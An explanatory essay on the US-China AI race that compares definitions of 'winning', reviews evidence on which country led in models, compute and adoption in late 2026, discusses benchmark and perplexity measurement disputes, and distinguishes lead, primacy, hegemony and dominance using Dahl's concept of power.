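# What "winning" an AI race would mean: strategic dominance as a goal and what it is worth

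## How AI came to be described as a race to be won

The "AI race" is the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Companies do most of the building, but governments have turned the competition into a contest that one nation is supposed to win. The US government made winning its declared policy in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with the words "Winning the Race" on its cover. The introduction describes the country as being in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and in the foreword President Donald Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Fourteen months later, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a social media post that Scribner reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only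 "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

Neither the plan nor the post describes what the world would look like once the United States had won. The White House compares the effort to the space race, which most people think ended with a Moon landing, but the Action Plan names no comparable public event for AI. The text contains several possible criteria for winning: the "largest AI ecosystem", the most powerful systems, leadership in applying them, and allies who build on American technology. But the White House does not say how large a lead would be enough, how long it would have to last, or whether success on one criterion would make up for failure on another. One country might, for example, build the best models while most of the world's offices use another country's cheaper ones.

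Official statements differ on whether the United States already has AI dominance. The executive order that Trump signed in January 2025 aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which implies that the country already had it (quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*). Six months later, the Action Plan set out to "achieve" dominance. On the day of its release, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" and said that America must "continue to be the dominant force in artificial intelligence" (White House, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The summary on the government's AI website, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, describes the country as "the global leader on data center construction, computing hardware performance, and models". If leading on those measures amounts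 to dominance, the United States has already won the race and now has to keep its lead. Otherwise, dominance requires something more, which none of these statements identifies.

In a July 2026 interview, Trump said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that the United States was "substantially number one" (Prokerala (2026), in *Trump says US must win AI race*). This implies that whoever is ahead will win later, but Trump did not say when or how. The size of the US lead is also disputed. When Trump claimed in January 2026 to be leading China "by a lot", the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim half true because the experts it consulted put the lead at a few months (Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*). The importance of a lead that short depends on what a country could do in that time.

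### From a school lesson to national policy

The best-known early statement that AI leadership means world power is President Vladimir Putin's remark to Russian schoolchildren on 1 September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) takes this wording from the Russian state outlet RT. Putin was speaking at a televised open lesson in the Yaroslavl region, where pupils were also shown videos about nuclear icebreakers, a new space launch centre and telemedicine, according to Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017).

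In remarks that are quoted less often, Putin went on to warn against letting anyone gain a monopoly and offered to share Russian know-how with other countries, according to an Associated Press story that Fox News ran as *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). In context, then, the sentence that others took up as a call to race was partly an argument against anyone winning. Still, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), credited Putin with bringing AI out of the laboratories and the Pentagon basement to the forefront of international politics.

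In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed a fairly specific goal for the AI race. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports to Congress each year on what trade with China means for national security (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Its leading recommendation that year was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The commission also wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules.

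The comparison is more definite than anything in the Action Plan. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had a product, and its scientists knew when they had made it. Acquiring AGI would at least be an identifiable event, but we would know only that one competitor had acquired it, not how that would affect the other.

By 2026, politicians in both major American parties described AI as a race. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, who argue that the race has no finish line, collect examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "speed wins" when he ordered AI into a range of military systems. The Republican senator Ted Cruz used the race to argue against European-style regulation. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will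 fall behind everywhere". Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Company heads used the same language. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, told Trump that "we are all in to make sure that America wins the AI race", according to a transcript at The American Presidency Project.

Schumer and Vance described defeat more vividly than any of these official texts describes victory. That may be part of the phrase's appeal, since people who disagree about what winning would bring can still agree that they do not want to lose.

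### What the competitors are building

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a model that qualifies one year is ordinary a year or two later. Developers train and run these models on compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Compute has become the easiest part of AI for governments to act on, because chips are physical objects, which officials can count and stop in transit much more easily than ideas.

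AGI has no agreed test, so one government could sincerely announce that it had AGI while its rival sincerely disputed the claim. The commission's definition was stricter than the one above, requiring AI to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Rendall and colleagues note that many researchers expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI would be far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice.

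The passage from AGI to superintelligence might be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, so that progress may speed itself up. Better AI writes better software for the next model, and it may also design better chips and help to produce more of them. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible now, given how much AI engineering coding agents already do. They also cite sceptics, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. One of the main disagreements in the subject is how strong this feedback loop would be. If it is strong, a small lead at the right moment could matter more than a large lead today, which is why the commission's kind of race seems urgent to its supporters.

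### What China's government says it wants

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, two months before Putin's lesson. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs and lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition, but its stated goal is a position in science and industry, and it contains no ambition to use AI to command other states.

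China's more recent policy emphasises putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council launched its "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. It aims for the uptake of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. That October, in its recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for China to seize the "commanding heights" in the industrial application of AI. Abroad, Beijing speaks of cooperation. It published a plan for global AI governance three days after Trump's Action Plan and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But it does not want to slow down. In September 2026, when the heads of leading American laboratories called for a slower pace, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised those calls and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would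 disrupt global governance of AI, as Scribner reported.

This leaves open whether China is racing to AGI in particular. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence did not support the American picture of China sprinting towards AGI or superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. He read Chinese policy as mainly about putting AI to use in the economy. Rendall and colleagues came to a similar view in 2026, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

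The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has named AGI as the firm's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that the company's ultimate aim was superintelligence. Chinese firms have ambitions much like those of American ones, but nobody has publicly shown that a state programme like the Manhattan Project is behind them.

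The chip trade gives a further but ambiguous hint. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government sprinting for AGI would presumably take every good chip on offer, so Bessent's account fits better with a government preparing for decades of competition, which might well refuse to depend on its rival for chips. But he is only one official, and he has an interest in presenting American chip policy as a success.

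At most, this evidence shows that China's government competes hard in AI and shows no public sign of a crash programme for AGI. Because the state is secretive, the lack of public signs is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere. The policy could also change quickly, particularly in response to what Beijing sees Washington doing.

### Why rivals may race without wanting to

Scholars of international relations have an old explanation for why states that would rather not race end up doing so. It starts from what they call international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their promises or come to their rescue. Each state must therefore look after its own safety.

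Anarchy leads to the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Suppose that Washington restricts chip exports only to protect itself. Chinese officials can see the restrictions but not the intentions behind them, so they invest heavily in domestic chips and models. Washington then takes that investment as proof that the race was real. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race is enough to set off this spiral. Rendall and colleagues add that AI may make it worse because AI capabilities, unlike planes or missiles, are hard to count, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

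Nuclear weapons have limited how far such a rivalry could go. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike, for example from submarines or mobile launchers that the attacker cannot find. Even a successful surprise attack on such a state would be ruinous for the attacker. The United States and China both have forces built to survive in this way. So anyone who expects an AI lead to let one of them dictate to the other has to explain why the other's nuclear forces would not prevent it.

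### Talks between competitors

During 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments began to manage the competition without ending it. During Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the working groups useful. The White House also announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the dialogue is not confined to systems far beyond human ability. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify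 using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third meeting of the year, and Ng, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), described hand-holding and a brief hug. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. In the same interview, AsiaOne reported, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the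 agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

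## What the prize is said to be, and how each version would be measured

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that to prevail over China in technology, Washington "needs a clear definition of success". For AI, American officials, company heads and their advisers use at least six definitions, and they often switch between them within a single speech. Four questions help clarify each one. What observation would show that someone had won? Is there an end point, or only a leader for the time being? Can both countries have the prize at once? And what further goal would the prize serve?

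### Six definitions of winning

By the most dramatic definition, the winner is whoever first builds AGI or superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and documents who holds it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors likened a country with the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors among the Aztecs. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

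This version has a finish line, but it is blurry because there is no agreed test for AGI. Only one country can reach AGI first, but the other can still develop it later. Amadori and colleagues set out three steps the doctrine needs for being first to matter: recursive self-improvement widens the gap, the leader turns its better AI into weapons, and it uses or threatens to use them to shut down everyone else's programme. AGI is therefore a means to military power, and being first is worth little if the gap does not widen.

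In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that five American companies were competing vigorously on frontier models. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that the fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched, though he added that this could change.

Other people want military superiority whether or not AGI ever arrives. Examples include Hegseth's "speed wins" and Sacks's warning, reported by MeriTalk in June 2025, that losing the race would "alter the balance of power in the world". Armed forces can count drones and run war games, but forces that looked superior on paper have lost wars. Only a war, or a crisis in which one side backed down, would show conclusively which side was superior. Even that would not end the contest, since the loser could rearm. Only one country can be superior, but both can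 have AI-equipped forces good enough to deter an attack, which may be all a government needs if it only wants to be safe.

Sacks has also given the only definition with a number and a date. He said in the same June speech that if American technology makes up "80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won". At an event in Pittsburgh he referred instead to American companies having "80% market share", according to Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that calculating market share was a major complication.

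A country can lead in its share of computing power, revenue or users without leading in all three. An Nvidia chip in Shanghai that runs a DeepSeek model adds to the American share of chips and to the Chinese share of models. A free Chinese model can have a hundred million users and add almost nothing to anyone's revenue. Sacks's target of 80 per cent of compute is also ambiguous, because it could cover only the chips that American firms control or every chip they designed, whoever owns it. An essay in Foreign Affairs put the share of the world's AI compute that American firms control at roughly 70 per cent, below his target. The share that they designed must be higher, and by that count the United States may already have won.

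Sacks would measure market share after five years, though customers could still switch later. Only one of the two countries can hold 80 per cent. Krishnan named economic dominance and national security as the benefits of market share. A company can profit from its share directly, but a state needs some further way to turn foreign customers into influence.

China's government, with its AI Plus targets, leans towards a different prize, putting AI to use at home. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that China's AI industry as a whole shares this priority and is also interested in more efficient models. The idea has supporters in the West. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, by McDonald and Burrows, calls the ability to deploy AI at scale "the real tiebreaker". RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* contrasts the sprint to AGI that national security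 circles imagine with a "diffusion marathon", in which AI spreads through the economy.

Uptake is easy to count but can be inflated. A phone could presumably count toward a target for AI devices even if its owner never opens the AI assistant on it. Higher output per worker would be better evidence, but it takes years to appear, and economists would argue over how much of it AI caused. A country never finishes adopting AI. Both countries can succeed completely, because a hospital in Ohio that uses AI to read scans takes nothing away from a hospital in Sichuan. Adoption is a means to prosperity, and it becomes a race only if a government cares whose economy grows faster.

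Another version of the prize is setting standards. According to the Action Plan passage quoted in Lawfare, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Vice President Vance, quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, wants American AI to remain "the gold standard worldwide". Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*. "Standards" covers both technical specifications, such as how an AI agent identifies itself to a bank, and political norms, such as what a model may tell its users about Tiananmen Square. An observer could check whose specifications foreign buyers write into their contracts and whose rules foreign parliaments copy.

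A standard can last for decades before engineers replace it, and both countries can share one, as they share the basic protocols of the internet. It is less clear what purpose setting standards would serve. In the Action Plan, a large ecosystem leads to setting standards. Sacks wants American technology to "become the standard" and would measure that by market share, so on his account the standard and the market share are nearly the same.

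The remaining definition of winning is stopping a rival from dominating. If Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and telecoms equipment, has 80 per cent of the market in five years, "that means we lost", Sacks said in remarks reported by CIO Dive. Amodei defended controls on chip exports on the ground that China's government would be "far more unfettered" in its aggression if its companies could match American AI. This kind of success has no clear date, because an official can always say that the danger has only receded. But both countries can achieve it and secure their independence, since neither needs to dominate the other to escape domination. It is also a much lower bar than Sacks's positive version. He has not called the wide range of outcomes between an American 80 per cent and a Huawei 80 per cent, including an even split, either victory or defeat.

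### Kahl and Mitre's five races

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, and Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND think that several of these contests are happening at once, and that the United States could win one and lose the rest. They made the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and summarised it in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

Kahl and Mitre give the United States a narrow lead in the race to innovate, which is the race for AGI. They credit the lead partly to export controls on advanced chips, but call it fragile because China's best models are only months behind and China is catching up through its own innovation and by stealing intellectual property. A retreat from federal research funding could also stall American progress. They doubt that reaching AGI first would decide much, since frontier models are becoming easier for everyone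 to get.

Kahl and Mitre think the American position is far more precarious in the other four races. One is to build AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. American agencies do not get early access to the latest models, they buy slowly, and their working culture resists change. China's policy of civil-military fusion requires commercial technology to serve the military, and Kahl and Mitre regard this as a structural advantage. This is probably their weakest judgement, because they describe American problems in some detail but assume that China's policy works. The Chinese military may have procurement troubles that outsiders do not see.

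In the race to build AI into the economy, they find that American companies excel at software but lag in physical industries. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is pioneering "dark factories", which run around the clock without human workers. The Chinese government sees automation as an answer to its ageing workforce, while in the United States the prospect of mass unemployment could cause instability.

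The next race is to supply the rest of the world with what Kahl and Mitre call the tech stack, meaning data, chips, data centres and technical standards. Market incentives draw American investment to wealthy partner countries. Much of Africa, Asia and Latin America gets less attention, and China is offering subsidised infrastructure and "good enough" AI systems there. Kahl and Mitre fear that these will bring surveillance and censorship.

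Kahl and Mitre's fifth race, a race to the bottom on safety, is one to avoid. Competition tempts the United States and China to cut corners, which raises the risk of misuse by terrorists or rogue states, unintended military escalation, and loss of control over a superintelligent system. Being ahead in this race would benefit no country. Kahl and Mitre want the two countries to cooperate narrowly on safety while competing on everything else, perhaps starting by sharing information about AI incidents.

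A policy that helps in one race can hurt in another. *The Real AI Race* points out that Sacks used the need to win to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Those sales make sense if the prize is market share. Kahl and Mitre, who want to protect the lead in innovation, ask for strict export controls. A government that has not decided which race matters most cannot tell whether a given chip sale brings it closer to winning.

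RAND (2026) has since restated the scheme as a "pentathlon" and now counts AI's benefits net of the damage from accidents, misuse and wider disruption, so a country could adopt AI fastest and still come out behind. Kahl went further in a later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*. According to its subtitle, neither country can achieve "true tech dominance".

### Who was ahead in late 2026

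The published gap between the best American and Chinese models changed a lot in 2026. In January, Sacks put the American lead at about six months in models, two years in chips and five years in chipmaking equipment, according to a podcast summary by Shortform. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, found that Chinese models trailed in performance by 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped the Frontend Code Arena leaderboard. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that America was in danger of losing the race. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put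 the gap at about 3 per cent by 9 October, the lowest on record.

Two months later the trend had reversed. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 27 November that Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind. The widest gap appears in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu that uses a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 8 December every model in the index's top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

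A score 18 points below a leader on 65 is about 28 per cent lower. Chinese developers cannot have gone from 3 per cent behind to 28 per cent behind in two months, so most of that change must come from how the gap was measured. Artificial Analysis had reweighted its index, so that questions it keeps private now make up 60 per cent of the score and complex tasks for AI agents make up 55 per cent (a question can be both). Huxiu finds Chinese models weak on the research and software engineering in the new tests. Some of the widening was real, though, since the best American score rose by 7 points in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

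The United States has an undisputed lead in compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at about nine to one in late October. The *Foreign Affairs* essay's figures, 70 per cent of world AI compute for American firms and around 10 for Chinese ones, imply seven to one. The advantage shrinks to about 3.5 to one when Parrack compares a single leading American laboratory with a Chinese counterpart. The laboratory ratio is more relevant if the prize is reaching AGI first, since compute speeds up research, while the national ratio is more relevant if the prize is being able to put more AI to work. American companies also plan to spend more. Brookings compared the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

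Adoption favours China in some places, but the evidence is patchier. Kahl and Mitre's point about industrial robots still applies, and the Huxiu article that reports the collapse in model rankings also says Chinese companies still lead in industrial and consumer applications. The Chinese public is also more optimistic about AI. In a Stanford poll that Sacks cited, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, against 39 per cent of Americans. Optimism doesn't necessarily mean greater adoption, though, and the United States may well be ahead in offices, where most of the work is done in software.

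Research output divides along similar lines. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, already dated, counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones, while China led in the number of AI papers and patents. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a changing group of dozens in China. The American position is stronger if winning means having the single best laboratory, but China has a good case if it means having research that would survive the failure of any one company.

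In December 2026 the United States was ahead in the race to AGI by some number of months and far ahead in compute. China was plausibly ahead in factories. It was less clear who led the market for models, because some American firms were choosing cheap Chinese models, but the price advantage of those models had begun to disappear. On the Artificial Analysis tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at an average cost of $1.01 a task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 42 at $5.08.

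### Why the scores are weak evidence of power

Most of these rankings rely on benchmarks, standard tests that quickly become too easy for the best models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam and one of the best-known benchmarks, Understanding AI reports that the top language model scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Near that ceiling, every good model gets nearly the same score. A follower can then appear to catch up while the leader is pulling away on tasks the test does not include. This may partly explain why a 3 per cent gap and a 28 per cent gap could appear in the same autumn.

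Assigning models to countries is also difficult. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models, under the United Kingdom. A ranking based on that table would credit the model to Britain, where the laboratory is based, but a ranking based on ownership would credit it to the United States.

Public rankings also cover only the models that outsiders can test. Developers keep stronger models to themselves, and those may matter most if the race is about using AI to build better AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most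 informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what goes on inside AI companies and offers three measurements to help, including the share of AI research that AI performs. But competition leads to redactions like those in METR's report, because the facts that would best establish a lead would often help a rival close it.

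Compute is easier to count, but it is an input. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, much less than outsiders had assumed. Anyone who had estimated those models' quality from their training compute would have got the relationship badly wrong.

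A good model is in turn only an input to power. A top-scoring model does not help an army that cannot buy it, which is Kahl and Mitre's complaint about the Pentagon. Parrack adds that the American lead in models is "functionally illusory" if China can take it over by stealing the models or by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs.

### The argument over perplexity

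In November and December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public over a measure that might outlast the benchmarks. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then test it on text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next word (or fragment of a word). The average of −log *p* is the model's loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, if the logarithm is natural. A perplexity of ten means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, and the scale has no ceiling like MMLU's, although nobody knows how low a score is possible.

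In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, even though, as he wrote, this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the change might be an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that it was, but noted that OpenAI itself admits there is little test data.

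Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, not the most.

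Perplexity is still useful for tracking one company's progress in pretraining despite this criticism, but it is less useful for telling which country is ahead. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan supports comparing only the shapes of two companies' loss curves, not their heights. OpenAI's test text comes from its private code, which it would be very unlikely to share with a Chinese competitor.

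Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, but they show how a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite even if the model is otherwise capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan also wants auditors inside the companies, and he would replace a single limit on loss with several measures, including a capability index and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Pachocki and Kaplan were both looking for a way to slow development safely. Under a speed limit, a developer gains by looking weaker than it is, but in a race it may gain by looking stronger, so a measure used for both would have to withstand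 both kinds of cheating.

### The six definitions compared

| Winning means | What would show it had happened | End point? | Can both sides have it? | What it is a means to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being first to AGI or superintelligence | A system that passes a test both sides accept; no such test exists | Yes, but a blurry one | Both can have AGI; only one can be first | Military and economic power, if the lead grows |
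| Military superiority | A war, or a crisis in which the rival backs down | No; the loser can rearm | No, though both can deter attack | Deterring or coercing other states |
| The largest share of the world market | An agreed share of compute, revenue or users, such as Sacks's 80 per cent | A date for reading the score, but no end | No; shares add up to 100 | Profit, and influence if customers cannot easily switch |
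| The fastest adoption at home | Higher output per worker because of AI | No | Both can adopt fully; only one can be fastest | Prosperity, which can also pay for armed forces |
| Setting standards and norms | Foreign buyers and lawmakers using one country's specifications and rules | No; engineers and governments replace them in time | Yes, if they share them | Market share and political influence |
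| Stopping a rival from dominating | The continued absence of a rival able to dictate terms | No | Yes | Independence |

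## Lead, superiority, primacy and dominance: what each word claims

The Action Plan's stated goal is dominance, which is about what a country can make others do rather than what it has, such as compute, market share or test scores. People who write about AI often treat "lead", "dominance" and the several terms between them as synonyms. The table lists the terms from the weakest claim to the strongest.

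| Term | What it claims about country A | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | A is ahead on a stated measure, by a stated amount, at a stated time | A may be behind on everything else |
| Strategic superiority | A has markedly stronger forces than a rival | The rival may behave just as it would have anyway |
| Primacy | A is the most powerful state across several kinds of power | Other states can still refuse what A asks |
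| Hegemony | A largely sets the rules that other states follow, by a mixture of force and consent | States that withdraw their consent may get away with it |
| Dominance | A can make other states comply on the matters that count, against their will | Some states, and some lesser matters, may be out of A's reach |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A could take complete control of the world | A may never do so |

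A state with superiority has a large lead in armed force. Primacy also requires a lead in other fields, such as wealth and technology. Hegemony requires other governments to follow the state's rules, dominance requires them to do so even when they object, and a decisive strategic advantage requires this without exception.

Scholars do not all use these words the same way. Barry Posen (2003), in *Command of the Commons*, uses "primacy" for a particular foreign policy. John Mearsheimer, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, calls a state a hegemon only if it is the one great power in its system. That meaning is closer to "dominance" in the table.

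The biggest step is from primacy to hegemony, because the first three terms describe resources and the last three describe control over others. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, draw this line between power as material resources and power as influence. By their figures, the United States had roughly a quarter of the world's economic output in 2006 and nearly half of its military spending. Those shares are enough to establish primacy, but establishing anything higher would require evidence of what other governments did because of those resources.

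Arguments about AI often take this step without defending it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He then says that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and asks whether it can keep "our preeminence over the authoritarian powers". Preeminence is primacy, which a country can lose and still survive, as Britain did in the twentieth century. Survival is at stake only if the winner can do as it likes with the loser, which means at least dominance.

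The same gap appears in the reasoning behind such claims, as set out by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing. AGI automates most labour, which speeds up economic and technological progress, and superiority in those fields turns into military superiority. Racers conclude that whoever controls AGI has a decisive strategic advantage, but these steps lead only to superiority, which is several rows higher in the table. AI might turn that superiority into a decisive advantage, but this needs a separate argument. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is more careful: it lists keeping an American lead and converting it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges, and treats measuring the lead as a further research problem.

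Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that the language of racing only makes sense for the strongest claim. They argue that a race needs a goal state, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race because GDP growth has none. A decisive strategic advantage would be a goal state, and they cannot see what else would be. If they are right, a politician who talks of winning the race but means only primacy is describing a competition that has no point at which someone wins.

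### Power over whom, and over what

The standard definition of power comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who waves the same drivers down a side street does have power over them, because they would otherwise have gone straight on.

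Dahl turned this into a measure. Let *w* be something A does, such as making a threat, and *x* the response A wants from B. The amount of A's power is then

*M* = P(*x* given *w*) − P(*x* without *w*).

Suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 per cent chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over his holiday reading, *M*, is the difference, 0.98. If the threat makes no difference, *M* is zero, however frightening the professor is. *M* can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn. American chip controls would be another example if they have led China to build its own chip industry faster than it otherwise would have.

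For Dahl, a full statement about A's power also names its base (the resources A can draw on), its means (what A does with them) and its scope (the responses A can bring about). Studies of nations' war potential deal with bases, as do nearly all measures of AI progress. Bases matter because they usually help to produce responses, but Dahl insists that comparing two states' resources is not the same as comparing their power.

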